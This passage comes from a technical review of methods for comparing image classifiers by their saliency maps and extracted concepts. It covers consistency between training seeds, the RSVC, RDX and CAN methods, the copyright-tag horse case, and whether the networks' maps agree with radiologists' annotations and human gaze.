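| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
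| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The first two columns of numbers show how well the networks predict the ratings. People don't agree perfectly, and the predictions vary between copies, so a single copy could be expected to reach at most 0.74 to 0.78. The best networks achieved about 80% of what was possible.

The second column shows a difference between the networks that is not visible in the first. People's ratings of authenticity had a correlation of 0.84 with their ratings of technical quality, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by detecting quality alone. VGG19's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with quality. If they were related to authenticity only through quality, we would expect their correlation with authenticity to be about 0.84 × 0.63 = 0.53, close to the actual 0.56. For Barlow Twins, the same calculation gives 0.50, well below the actual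 0.62. We can therefore tell without a saliency map that the two networks used different information, despite their similar scores.

The last three columns compare the maps of each network's ten copies, and most of the correlations are high. To compare designs, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten Grad-CAM maps of each network and compared the averages. The correlations were low to moderate among the four networks other than the VGGs, and the VGG maps differed from the rest. LIME maps also had low correlations between designs, and those of the two VGGs were the most alike. The third method blackened a small square centred on each pixel, at three sizes, and measured the change in the predicted rating. Its maps had correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGGs.

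The maps of different designs were very similar on some images and had little in common on others, which the averages don't show.

Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that if several networks predict human ratings well but highlight different parts of an image, their predictions alone are no reason to treat one network's map as the cue that people use. They don't claim that every map is wrong. One design might be closer to human judgment than the others, or each might capture a different cue, but telling which would require evidence from people.

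The argument is sound, but the experiment doesn't show how much maps can differ between networks that give the same answers. Two sets of predictions that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the ratings could have no correlation with each other. The study reports how closely predictions match between copies of the same design, but not between different designs. Averaging the predictions of all 60 copies raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best single design in that experiment, so the designs must have made partly different errors. Some of the differences between their maps may therefore reflect differences in their predictions.

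The choice of layer may also explain DenseNet161's low Grad-CAM consistency. The maps came from its last convolutional layer, which supplies only 48 of the 2,208 feature maps that reach the head. The share is similarly small in the DenseNet-201 whose class test changed with the layer. The researchers also removed about 41% of the feature maps from DenseNet161's last convolutional layer because removing them improved predictions on the test images. With LIME, which doesn't depend on the choice of layer, DenseNet161 was as consistent as most of the other networks.

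### When a difference between designs counts

The practical rule is that a difference between two designs counts only where it exceeds the difference within control pairs. The two designs may not be equally stable, so both need copies. Let $r_{AA}$ be the average correlation between the maps of two copies of design A, $r_{BB}$ the same for design B, and $r_{AB}$ the average correlation between a copy of A and a copy of B. If each copy's map is the typical map of its design plus random variation, the highest correlation we can expect between the designs is

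$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}$$

Re Depaolini and Hasson use the same formula to estimate how well a single copy could predict human ratings. For maps, if $r_{AA} = 0.64$ and $r_{BB} = 0.81$, the maximum correlation is 0.72. If the correlation between the designs is 0.70, there is almost nothing left for a difference in design to explain. If it is 0.36, only half the maximum, the designs probably do differ.

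A few copies of each design are not enough to be confident that the designs differ. With three copies of each, there are only ten ways to divide the six networks into two groups of three. If the designs did not differ, the true division would still give the largest gap one time in ten. With four copies of each, there are 35 divisions, and the chance falls to about one in 35. Comparing more images doesn't replace additional copies, because the comparisons would still use networks from the same few training runs.

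The authenticity study follows this rule only in part. The LIME correlation between copies is 0.88 for Barlow Twins and 0.86 for ResNet152, so the correlation between the two designs could be at most about 0.87. The measured correlations between designs are far lower. But the ten copies of each design differ only in the weights of the head. Copies trained from scratch would probably have less similar maps, which would lower the maximum, so less of the difference could be attributed to design. The researchers compared copies only with Grad-CAM and LIME, and not with the method that blackens squares, which takes around two hours to map one image for all 60 copies. That method therefore has no maximum to compare against, and its correlations near zero could reflect noise.

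The rule applies to claims about designs. If a hospital wants to know whether its two networks rely on different parts of an X-ray, a difference caused by the random seed is as real as one caused by the design. The control pair then helps explain where the difference came from.

### Many equally accurate networks for one task

When many equally good models have different explanations, researchers call it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Training produces one of these models, and the random seed may determine which. A saliency map of that model describes only one of many possible solutions, so it can't show which part of the image the task requires.

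In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) call models equivalent if their accuracies don't differ by a statistically significant amount, and call an input concordant if the equivalent models all give it the same answer. Differences between explanations on concordant inputs can't result from different answers or from one model being better. Applying these definitions to images would close the gap in the authenticity study, for example by comparing regions only on images that two equally accurate networks rate nearly the same.

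Bogaert and colleagues trained CamemBERT, a transformer for French text, with different seeds to tell opinion articles from news reports. The accuracies were similar, but the words that most influenced the answer varied from seed to seed. The researchers argue that explaining a single model is not enough in such cases, and that studies should report how the explanations are distributed over many seeds. If every possible explanation were equally common, choosing one would be arbitrary.

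For images, one could count how many copies of a network include each part of an image in their region of interest. Suppose all ten copies include a flamingo's beak, but only five include its legs. This design and training set then consistently produce networks that rely on the beak, while whether a copy also relies on the legs depends on chance. A single map that includes both parts would not show this difference.

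Another option is to choose a more stable type of model, though this can reduce accuracy. Bogaert and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier on linguistic features, which gave the same explanation every time but was slightly less accurate. The support vector machine of Watson and colleagues was likewise more consistent and less accurate than the convolutional networks. Both models are stable because their training problem has a single solution, and the explanation will be just as stable if that solution relies on a misleading cue. Similarly, Re Depaolini and Hasson found that their networks' predictions were not significantly more accurate on images for which the ten copies had more similar maps.

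When networks are about equally accurate, people can add a training requirement that determines which one the training produces. Park and colleagues did this with their matching term in the ImageNet experiment with 60% pruning. Accuracy was 73.31% without the term and 73.32% with it, but the score for how well the map fits the object's outline rose from 76.0 to 80.9.

Instead of choosing one network, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged all 60 predictions. This gave better predictions and a single map per image, made by hiding parts of the image and measuring the change in the average. The map explains the average, not any individual network's prediction. Each map took several hours to compute. The researchers tried LIME as a faster substitute, but its maps had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6 with the slower ones.

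## When both networks use the same region, do they see the same thing in it?

A region of interest shows where a network's evidence lies, but not what the network detects there. Two networks may both mark the body of a flamingo, one because the body is pink and the other because of its outline. Their regions would match, and so would their answers on most photographs. A black-and-white photograph would reveal the difference, because only the second network could still recognise the bird.

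That test requires someone to suspect colour first. Comparing the networks' internal activity can suggest what to test for. Just before the classifier, many convolutional networks average each of their last feature maps to get a list of numbers called the activation vector. The vectors of two networks can't be compared number by number, because the twelfth feature map of one has no particular relation to the twelfth of the other. But researchers can compare how the two networks respond to the same set of images. Older measures reduce this comparison to a single number, which shows how similar the networks are but not what they have in common.

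### How RSVC extracts and compares concepts

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) presents RSVC, a method that finds each network's concepts and checks whether the other network has them too. It works on one class at a time and takes, for each network, 100 images that the network assigns to that class, rightly or wrongly, so that the concepts also cover the network's mistakes. It cuts each image into 16 patches of 64 by 64 pixels, enlarges each patch to the normal input size and runs it through the network.

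This gives a table of activity $A$, with one row per patch and one column per feature map. RSVC approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept, which is a pattern of activity across the feature maps. $U$ records how strongly each concept is present in each patch. Suppose a network has three feature maps, and its concepts for the class "blue jay" include a tail, with the pattern (2, 0, 1), and sky, with the pattern (0, 3, 1). A patch with the activity (4, 3, 3) is then twice the tail plus once the sky, so its row in $U$ is (2, 1). People choose the names "tail" and "sky" after looking at the patches with the highest values for each concept.

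The simplest comparison would correlate each concept of one network with each concept of the other. This can miss a match. If one network has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while the other has a separate concept for each, neither of the two would match the first one well, although both networks detect the same parts. RSVC therefore predicts each concept from the whole activation vector of the other network. It finds weights $W^*$ that turn the second network's activity into the best estimate of the first network's concept values:

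$$A_2\,W^*_{2\to1} = U_{2\to1}$$

A penalty keeps most weights at zero, so the prediction relies on few feature maps. The similarity of a concept is the correlation between the predicted and actual values on new images. If the actual values for four patches are 4, 3, 1 and 0, a prediction of 3, 3, 1 and 1 gives a correlation of 0.95, and a prediction of 3, 1, 1 and 3 gives 0. RSVC runs the comparison in both directions, since each network may have concepts that the other lacks.

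### Concepts that only one network has

Kondapaneni and colleagues first tried RSVC on a difference they had planted. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on bird photographs and added a small pink square to some of the pictures. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one duck, the common eider, so it helped identify the species. For the second, it appeared on half of all pictures regardless of species, so it didn't help. Both networks reached an accuracy of about 34%. The first network had a concept for the square, and that concept's similarity to anything in the second network was close to 0. Two other eider concepts, the black and white plumage and the water in the background, had very high similarity. A saliency map might also have exposed this difference, because the square occupies a separate region of the image.

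They then compared four pairs of published networks:

| Pair | Accuracy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 70.6% and 79.8% | Depth |
| ViT-S and ViT-L | 81.3% and 85.8% | Size |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | 79.8% and 81.3% | Convolutional network or transformer |
| DINO and MAE | Roughly equal, on bird photographs | Method of pretraining |

Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, so the networks in each pair had much in common. But every pair except DINO and MAE had some concepts that one network relied on fairly heavily and the other predicted poorly.

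One of these belonged to ResNet-50 and the class "barbell", and the patches with the highest values showed hands lifting a barbell. To find out what ViT-S lacked, Kondapaneni and colleagues looked at the patches where its prediction was most wrong. The prediction was too high for weight plates and gym equipment, and too low for hands and for people around the equipment. They conclude that ViT-S has no feature for hands lifting weights. Looking only at the patches with the highest values could have hidden this difference, because two concepts can share their strongest examples and differ on everything else.

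The same display suggests that ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 represent "rugby ball" differently. ResNet-50 had a concept that combined the ball with a player's arms. The prediction from ResNet-18 was too high for close-ups of balls and for players' legs, which suggests that ResNet-18 detects balls and legs separately and has no feature for arms.

The conclusion that ViT-S has no feature for the hands is a strong one for RSVC, which looks for the concept in only one layer and only as a weighted sum of that layer's activity. ViT-S might still represent the hands earlier in the network or in a more complicated form. The difference between the networks may also come from their training rather than their designs. The published ViT-S was trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, before its final training on ImageNet, while the ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet alone.

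In another experiment, closer to the flamingo example, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and cars, and another on birds only. They then retrained just the final layer of the second network so that it could classify cars too. The first network had a concept for the racing stripe of a Shelby Mustang. The second sometimes confused the stripe with the colour blue, whatever the model of car. Its own car concepts combined a car with a particular colour, such as orange or yellow. Both networks might therefore mark the bonnet of a blue Mustang, the first for the stripe and the second for the paint. The researchers chose concepts that were easy to interpret, and they caution that these don't fully explain how the networks behave.

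Randomness in training seems to matter less here than it did in the saliency maps of Watson and colleagues. Two ResNet-18s trained on birds from different seeds had highly similar concepts. Two copies of DINO had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for DINO and MAE. However, the DINO copies shared pretrained weights and differed only in the seed of the last stage of training. The results are compatible with those of Watson and colleagues because RSVC allows one network to express a concept through any combination of its feature maps, while Watson and colleagues used a test that detects very small differences.

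### Does a missing concept affect the output?

A concept can be unique to one network and still have no influence on its answers. RSVC measures a concept's importance with a version of integrated gradients that starts from a concept value of zero instead of a baseline image.

A replacement test then connects importance with similarity:

1. Take the concept values of the first network and replace those of one concept with the values predicted from the second network.
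2. Rebuild the activity from $U$ and $W$, and pass it through the first network's final layer.
3. Do the same with values predicted from the first network's own activity, which serve as the reference because even this prediction is imperfect.
4. Compare the two results by their activity, their class probabilities and their answers.

When the second network predicted an important concept badly, the probabilities changed more and the answers changed more often. For unimportant concepts, a bad prediction made no difference to the probabilities. Much of the difference between networks came from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance acting together, so a single striking concept like the lifted barbell may account for only a small part of it.

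The replacement test shows that ResNet-50 uses a concept, but it doesn't show that ViT-S gives different answers because it lacks that concept. ViT-S may recognise a barbell just as well from the weight plates, and Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that many strategies can lead to the right answer. A more direct test would hide the hands in one copy of each barbell photograph and an equally large area elsewhere in a second copy, then compare how much confidence each network loses. If the concept matters as RSVC suggests, hiding the hands should lower ResNet-50's confidence more than ViT-S's.

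### Groups of images that only one network forms

RSVC extracts each network's concepts separately, so two similar networks may produce concepts that overlap almost entirely. RDX, a second method from the same researchers, starts from the differences instead (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025, *Representational Difference Explanations*). It looks for groups of images that are close together in network A but far apart in network B, and treats each group as a concept.

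RDX first runs the same images through both networks. For each image $i$, it ranks all the others by how close their activation vectors are, so $d_A(i,j) = 1$ means that $j$ is the nearest neighbour of $i$ in network A. Ranks are comparable between networks even when the distances are on different scales. The next step compares the two ranks:

$$G_{ij} = \tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{d_A(i,j)-d_B(i,j)}{\min\big(d_A(i,j),\,d_B(i,j)\big)}\right)$$

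The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly it approaches these limits. Suppose one image has rank 1 in A and 101 in B, and another has rank 500 in A and 600 in B. Both differ by 100 places, but only the first image is a near-identical match in one network and not in the other. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the first image gets a value of −1.00 and the second −0.02.

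RDX converts these values into affinities using $e^{-5G}$, which gives about 148 for the first pair and 1.1 for the second. A standard clustering procedure then groups images that have high affinity with one another. RDX discards the group with the lowest average affinity, which mostly contains images that both networks arrange alike. It shows a grid of nine images from each remaining group. Swapping A and B gives the groups that only B forms.

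To check the grids, the researchers measure how often two images in a grid are closer in A than in B, which they call the binary success rate. Nine images give 72 comparisons, because the other eight are ranked by their closeness to each image. If the images are closer in A in 54 of these comparisons, the rate is 0.75. RDX had a higher rate than the older methods in all the experiments, but this is weak evidence on its own because RDX chooses its images by almost the same criterion. The researchers also found that two versions of RDX could have similar rates while one focused much more clearly on the real difference, and they advise against optimising the rate directly.

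Planted differences provide a better test. The first involved an early and a later version of a small convolutional network that classified handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, with accuracies of 94% and 98%. Three older methods failed to explain the gap:

- Non-negative matrix factorisation, which RSVC also uses for convolutional networks, produced practically the same grids for both versions.
- K-means, which groups images by distance, did the same.
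- A sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector with a few learned concepts, gave the impression that the weaker version separated the digits better.

RDX showed oddly written 3s, 5s and 8s that the early version placed close together and the later one kept apart. In the reverse comparison, it showed difficult 3s and 5s, but no 8s, that only the later version grouped correctly. This fits a separate check, in which classifiers based on the two versions gave the same answer for 98% of the 8s but only 95% of the 3s and 5s.

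In another test, one network learned to give upside-down digits their usual labels, and a second learned new labels for them. RDX showed that the first network mixed upright and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s. The grids from k-means and matrix factorisation seemed random. In a test with birds, the researchers described each picture by 112 scores for features such as plumage, then deleted the score for spotted wings. After the deletion, RDX found groups that mixed spotted and plain wings, while matrix factorisation again gave matching grids with and without the score.

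These tests did not include RSVC. The older methods failed largely because they show the most typical images of a concept, and two good networks usually agree on those. RSVC shows the patches with the worst predictions, so it might have done better.

### What RDX found in real pairs

The real networks in the study were all transformers. The first comparison was between DINO and its successor, DINOv2, on ImageNet pictures of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. The groups of images unique to DINOv2 were mostly based on the animals, such as tan gibbons and gibbons with white cheeks. Those unique to DINO were based on the setting or the quality of the picture: siamangs on grass, various primates behind fences, and blurry shots taken through glass. Although the two networks arranged the images quite differently, simple classifiers trained on their activity were almost equally accurate on these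 classes, at 91.8% for DINO and 92.1% for DINOv2.

The second pair was CLIP and a version trained further on wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist. On four species of maple, a classifier based on CLIP reached 75.2% accuracy and one based on the retrained version reached 79.6%. The retrained version had separate groups for red maples and silver maples in autumn colours. CLIP grouped these images less tightly, perhaps because it arranged leaves more by colour than by species, but both classifiers did reasonably well on them. The clearest gap in accuracy was on a less striking group of nine images of young, bushy trees among rocks and water, most of them silver maples. The retrained version's classifier was right on eight of these and CLIP's on four. Nine images are too few to settle what caused the overall gap, but the example shows that the most visible difference in grouping may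 not be the one that affects the answers.

A linear transformation can reweight and mix the numbers in one network's activation vectors to match the other network's as closely as possible. Some differences in grouping disappear after this adjustment. For example, RDX found a group of maples in autumn foliage that seemed to exist only in CLIP, but the group no longer appeared after the adjustment, so both networks represented the information and weighted it differently. A classifier's final layer also reweights the activity, so it could cancel such a difference. Differences that remain after the adjustment are more likely to explain why the networks give different answers. The researchers describe the link between RDX's groups and classification as unfinished work. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) uses the measure during training to guide a student network towards its teacher.

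### Matching neurons by the words that describe them

*CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) starts with named concepts, whereas RSVC and RDX leave naming to the end. CAN stands for concept-aligned neurons, and a neuron here means a single feature map in a convolutional network. The user chooses one layer from each network and a set of unlabelled images. For every image, the tool records each neuron's strongest response, and CLIP scores how well the image fits each of a large set of words. A neuron matches a word if the images that activate it most are also the ones CLIP associates with that word.

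Each neuron then has a list of scores, one per word, and these lists can be compared even between networks with different designs and different numbers of neurons. A scatter plot places neurons with similar lists close together and colours them by network. A cluster of mixed colours indicates that both networks respond to something similar, while a cluster of one colour indicates something that only one network detects. A second view arranges the words in the WordNet hierarchy, from "entity" down to breeds of dog, with bars showing the share of each network's neurons that match each word. To check the words, the user can select a group of neurons in the plot and see the images that activate them.

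In the main example, Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s on separate parts of ImageNet. One learned 550 classes of artificial objects, such as tools and furniture, and the other learned 450 classes of natural ones, such as animals and plants. The networks had no class in common, so their saliency maps could not be compared for the same class. In the plot, neurons from both networks formed a cluster for underwater scenes. The first network's neurons matched "snorkel" and "oxygen mask", while the second network's neurons responded to anemone fish, sea slugs and flatworms. Both networks also had neurons for "sled dog". The first network's neurons responded to dogs at work and to the sleds, while the second network's neurons responded to the dogs themselves, mostly photographed in residential areas.

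The sled dogs show that a shared name can hide a difference in content, which was visible only in the example images. But CAN doesn't measure whether a neuron affects the output, and it has no counterpart to the replacement test. The artificial-object network has neurons for dogs pulling sleds, for example, but the tool can't show whether the network's answer for a picture of a sled depends on the dogs. The evaluation was also small. Three people explored the tool and were interviewed, but they had no planted differences to find.

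### Do different neighbours mean different answers?

In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the link between features and answers in three transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. For each test image, they used each network to find the 50 most similar ImageNet training images. Their agreement score is the share of CLIP's 50 images also found using another network, averaged over the other two networks. If DINOv2 shares 10 of them and the supervised transformer 20, the score is 0.3.

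They also trained a simple classifier on the activity of each network and tested all three classifiers on 10,000 images. All three were correct on 24.1% of the images with an agreement score below 0.10 and on 68.3% of those with a score of 0.40 or higher.

An unusual or unclear picture may both scatter the neighbours and mislead every classifier, so the figures don't establish that networks give different answers because they group images differently. One of the study's results supports this reading. A small additional network, given only CLIP's activity, could partly predict how well three other networks agreed among themselves, with a correlation of 0.58. Agreement therefore depends partly on the image and not only on which networks are involved. The share of images that all three classifiers get right also doesn't measure disagreement alone, since it falls both when their answers differ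 and when all three make the same mistake. Counting how often their answers differ on equally difficult images would be more informative.

The link was weaker in a further test on nine other datasets, which used only CLIP's classifier. The rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the classifier's probabilities averaged 0.18, ranging from 0.09 for cars and satellite images to 0.32 for food. For the primates, different groupings supported nearly equal accuracy. Together, these results suggest that a difference in features is a reason to compare the networks' answers directly, but not a reliable measure of how much those answers differ.

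### How concepts depend on the method and the viewer

The extraction method partly determines which concepts a comparison can find. In RSVC, each patch covers only about 8% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. A patch that size can show a flamingo's colour but usually not its whole outline, so RSVC may miss a network's reliance on overall shape, which is half of the difference in the flamingo example. When Kondapaneni and colleagues raised the number of concepts from 10 to 20 per class, the number of dissimilar concepts grew disproportionately, so a count of "unique" concepts means little unless this setting is also given. CAN's results depend on the choice of layer. In a ResNet-34, most neurons in an early layer matched colours, so comparing an early layer of one network with a late layer of another would make the first network seem to detect only colours.

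Some researchers avoid part of the problem by learning a single set of concepts for several networks at once. *SPARC* (2025) requires each concept to be active in all the networks or in none. This makes the concepts easy to compare but leaves little room for concepts that only one network has. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates shared concepts, such as clouds, children and distinctive textures, from private ones that depend on a particular network. This approach is better suited to comparing networks.

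RSVC takes its patches evenly from the whole image, and RDX compares whole images, so neither confines its concepts to a region of interest. To find out what two networks detect in a region that both mark, one could extract concepts only from patches inside it. *Interpreting and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) makes the related proposal to check the concept assigned to a neuron against the neuron's relevance in the region of interest.

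Naming concepts can also introduce errors. Kondapaneni and colleagues describe a concept for roundness that responds to all rounded shapes but most strongly to circles. A viewer who sees only the strongest examples would call it "circle". CAN uses CLIP to name neurons, and CLIP matched some neurons for dogs with the names Tyson, Leo and Bailey, probably because people use such names when they caption pictures of their pets. CLIP also misidentified a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon" in the images of Augustin and colleagues.

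People and programs can also describe the same images differently. In the RDX study, the researchers and the language model ChatGPT-4o both described groups of crow and raven photographs from one comparison. For the fourth group unique to the retrained CLIP, the researchers reported perched crows in urban settings, while ChatGPT-4o reported birds flying in the sky. In the RSVC study, ChatGPT-4o compared six pairs of image collages and found a difference in meaning every time, but the researchers had selected the concepts for being dissimilar. Including pairs drawn from the same concept would show how often it reports a difference where there is none.

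## Do the regions show which of the two networks to trust?

Choosing which of two networks to trust means predicting which will make fewer mistakes on images unlike those in the test set. Regions of interest can help only if there is a standard for which parts of an image a network should use. That standard can be a reference region, such as the outline of an object or the area a doctor marked on an X-ray, or the judgement of people who look at the networks' regions.

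### The horse and the copyright tag

In one well-known comparison, the maps showed a difference that was barely visible in the scores. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a deep convolutional network with a Fisher-vector classifier, an older kind of program that describes many small patches of an image by their edges, summarises how the descriptions vary, and classifies the summary. Both learned the 20 classes of Pascal VOC 2007. The table gives average precision, which is 100% if a classifier scores every image that contains a class above every image that doesn't.

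| Classifier | Horse | Average of 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector | 80.5% | 60.0% |
| Deep network | 81.6% | 72.1% |

The deep network and the Fisher-vector classifier performed almost equally well on horses, although the deep network did much better overall. Lapuschkin and colleagues mapped the regions each model relied on using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the older method that R-LRP modifies. The deep network's map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher-vector classifier's map highlighted a copyright tag at the edge of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The training and test pictures came from the same collection, so relying on the tag worked for both.

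*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) confirmed this by editing pictures. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a picture of a car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto it.

The edits are stronger evidence than the map, because they show that changing the tag alone changes the answer. The classifier must also use other evidence, since four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag and its average precision is 80.5%. Still, its reliance on the tag is reason enough to prefer the deep network on photographs from any other source.

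### Radiologists' annotations

Anyone can see that a copyright tag isn't part of a horse, but for an X-ray the reference has to come from an expert. *Is our attention misplaced?* (Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, January 2026) compared a ResNet50 and a vision transformer with radiologists' annotations on chest X-rays and mammograms. The networks had to separate healthy chest X-rays from abnormal ones, and healthy mammograms from malignant ones. The test sets held 3,000 chest X-rays and 1,536 mammograms.

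The researchers made the ResNet50's maps with the grey-square method and the transformer's with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final summary. They kept the areas above a threshold of 0.5 and calculated the share of pixels that the map and the annotation either both marked or both left unmarked.

| Network | Images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement |
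|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Chest X-rays | 70.4% | 78.6% | 66.3% | 88.1% |
| Transformer | Chest X-rays | 77.4% | 61.3% | 84.8% | 94.7% |
| ResNet50 | Mammograms | 90.3% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 94.9% |
| Transformer | Mammograms | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that a network detects, and specificity is the share of healthy images that it classifies as healthy. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the transformers perform better overall and agree more with radiologists.

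The agreement figures are weak support for this, because most of an image is normally unmarked. Suppose a radiologist marks 5 of 100 cells. One network's map covers those 5 and 7 others, and another's covers only one cell, outside the marked area. The first map differs from the radiologist's marks on 7 cells and the second on 6, so the first has 93% agreement and the second has 94%, despite missing the abnormality completely. Intersection over union would be 0.42 for the first map and 0 for the second. A healthy image has no annotation, so an empty map would have 100% agreement. The transformers' higher agreement could therefore simply mean that their maps mark fewer pixels.

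On chest X-rays, the transformer has the higher agreement but also misses more disease. Out of 1,000 abnormal X-rays, it would miss about 387, while the ResNet50 would miss about 214. A hospital that wants to catch as many cases as possible might prefer the ResNet50. A lower cut-off for "abnormal" would raise the transformer's sensitivity but also cause more false alarms, so anyone choosing between the two should compare them at the same specificity.

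The networks also differ in training, not only in design. The ResNet50 kept its ImageNet weights, and only a new final layer was trained, while the transformer was first trained to reconstruct X-rays or mammograms with 75% of each image hidden. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in training may explain part of the result. They also point out that radiologists differ among themselves, and that the chest annotations are rectangles, which include pixels of no medical interest.

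### Where people look

Eye tracking provides a reference without anyone having to draw a region. *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, from October 2026, uses it to compare a ResNet50, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, which reads the patches of an image in sequence and keeps a running summary. None of the networks was trained on the gaze records.

The records came from three different situations. Twenty-five people without special knowledge of birds compared two similar species, then had three seconds to classify a photograph of one of them. One radiologist read 1,083 chest X-rays. Twenty people looked freely at 120 faces with happy, sad or neutral expressions.

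For test images, the table shows each network's accuracy and the correlation between its maps and human gaze. In the "frozen" transformer, training changed only the final layer and the starting values of the summary.

| Network and method | Birds: accuracy | Gaze | X-rays: accuracy | Gaze | Faces: accuracy | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 84.5% | 0.74 | 78.5% | 0.15 | 96.3% | 0.68 |
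| ResNet50, Score-CAM | 84.5% | 0.69 | 78.5% | 0.35 | 96.3% | 0.71 |
| Transformer, LRP | 87.6% | 0.60 | 81.3% | 0.16 | 97.9% | 0.46 |
| Frozen transformer, LRP | 83.7% | 0.57 | 73.8% | −0.04 | 70.2% | 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba, LRP | 84.3% | 0.13 | 63.6% | −0.01 | 97.2% | −0.11 |

Agreement with human gaze would be a poor way to choose the most accurate network. On birds and faces, the ResNet50 agrees best with human gaze, but the transformer is more accurate. Vision Mamba is about as accurate as the ResNet50 on both, yet its maps have little or no relation to gaze. The X-ray accuracies come from only 107 images, and the transformer got three more of them right than the ResNet50 did.

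The explanation method can also affect which network seems closer to people. On X-rays, the ResNet50 and the transformer agree with the radiologist about equally well under Grad-CAM, but under Score-CAM the ResNet50 agrees more than twice as well as the transformer. Vision Mamba's maps come from a version of LRP made for its architecture, so its low correlations may reflect the method as much as the network.

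A second measure leads to a different ranking. Jensen-Shannon similarity treats the map $P$ and the gaze record $Q$ as distributions that each add up to 1, and compares both with their average $M$:

$$\text{JSS} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_u P_u \log_2\frac{P_u}{M_u} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_u Q_u \log_2\frac{Q_u}{M_u}$$

Similarity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no cells. On X-rays, Vision Mamba has the highest similarity, at 0.82, although it has the lowest accuracy and a correlation of about zero. The researchers take this to mean that the model's maps mark the right region but with the wrong strengths.

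That interpretation is doubtful. If the map and the gaze record shared a limited region and were empty elsewhere, both would be above average inside it and below average outside it, so the correlation would be positive. High similarity without correlation suggests maps that are spread thinly over most of the image. Four cells are enough to show the effect. Suppose the gaze values are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

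| Map | Values | Similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All saliency on the most viewed cell | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Almost flat | 0.26, 0.24, 0.24, 0.26 | 0.96 | 0 |

The almost flat map does not indicate where people look, yet its similarity is much higher than the other map's. Scoring a completely flat map against the radiologist's gaze would show how much of Vision Mamba's 0.82 comes from this effect.

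The same problem affects the researchers' conclusion that freezing the transformer during training can make explanations of medical images more meaningful. Freezing raised the transformer's similarity to the radiologist's gaze from 0.48 to 0.65, but the correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04, and the network got eight more of the 107 X-rays wrong.

The correlations for birds and faces need a control like the centre crops of Dallain and colleagues. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, so a fixed blob there might correlate well with gaze. The study reports no such baseline.

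The study also compares the networks' maps, using Grad-CAM for the ResNet50. The correlation between the ResNet50's maps and the transformer's was 0.74 on birds, 0.70 on faces and 0.22 on X-rays. Vision Mamba's maps correlated with neither (−0.04 to 0.16).

The similarity of the networks' maps didn't show which networks would correct each other's mistakes. The ResNet50 and Vision Mamba had almost unrelated maps on both faces and birds. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy on faces to 99.3%, above either network alone, but lowered it on birds to 82.2%, below both. The ResNet50 and the transformer had similar maps on faces, and combining them still raised accuracy to 99.1%.

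### Outside the reference and right, inside it and wrong

The faces show how a network can be right while relying on areas that people look at less. Viewers looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while the ResNet50's maps were strongest around the mouth and cheeks. The researchers suggest that the network relies too heavily on the mouth, but the shape of the mouth is good evidence for telling a happy face from a sad one. The viewers were also looking freely rather than trying to name the expression, so their gaze doesn't show which parts of the face they would use for that task.

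A record of a radiologist's gaze has a similar limitation, because it includes time spent checking healthy areas to rule out disease. An annotation may instead include too little, marking one sign of a disease but not another. An image can contain several regions that are each enough for the right answer, as in the goldfinch example, but a reference usually records only one of them.

A network can also rely on a misleading cue inside the reference region. Suppose a network learns to detect a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The tube runs through the affected part of the chest, so the network's map would overlap well with a radiologist's annotation. The network would still fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

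A region outside the reference is therefore a reason to test the network rather than reject it. When the region falls inside the reference, we still don't know what the network detects there. In both cases, a useful next step is the test that settled the horse case, which is to change only the suspected cue and see whether the network's answer changes. For the lung, that would mean comparing X-rays with and without the tube.

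### Choosing between two networks by their maps

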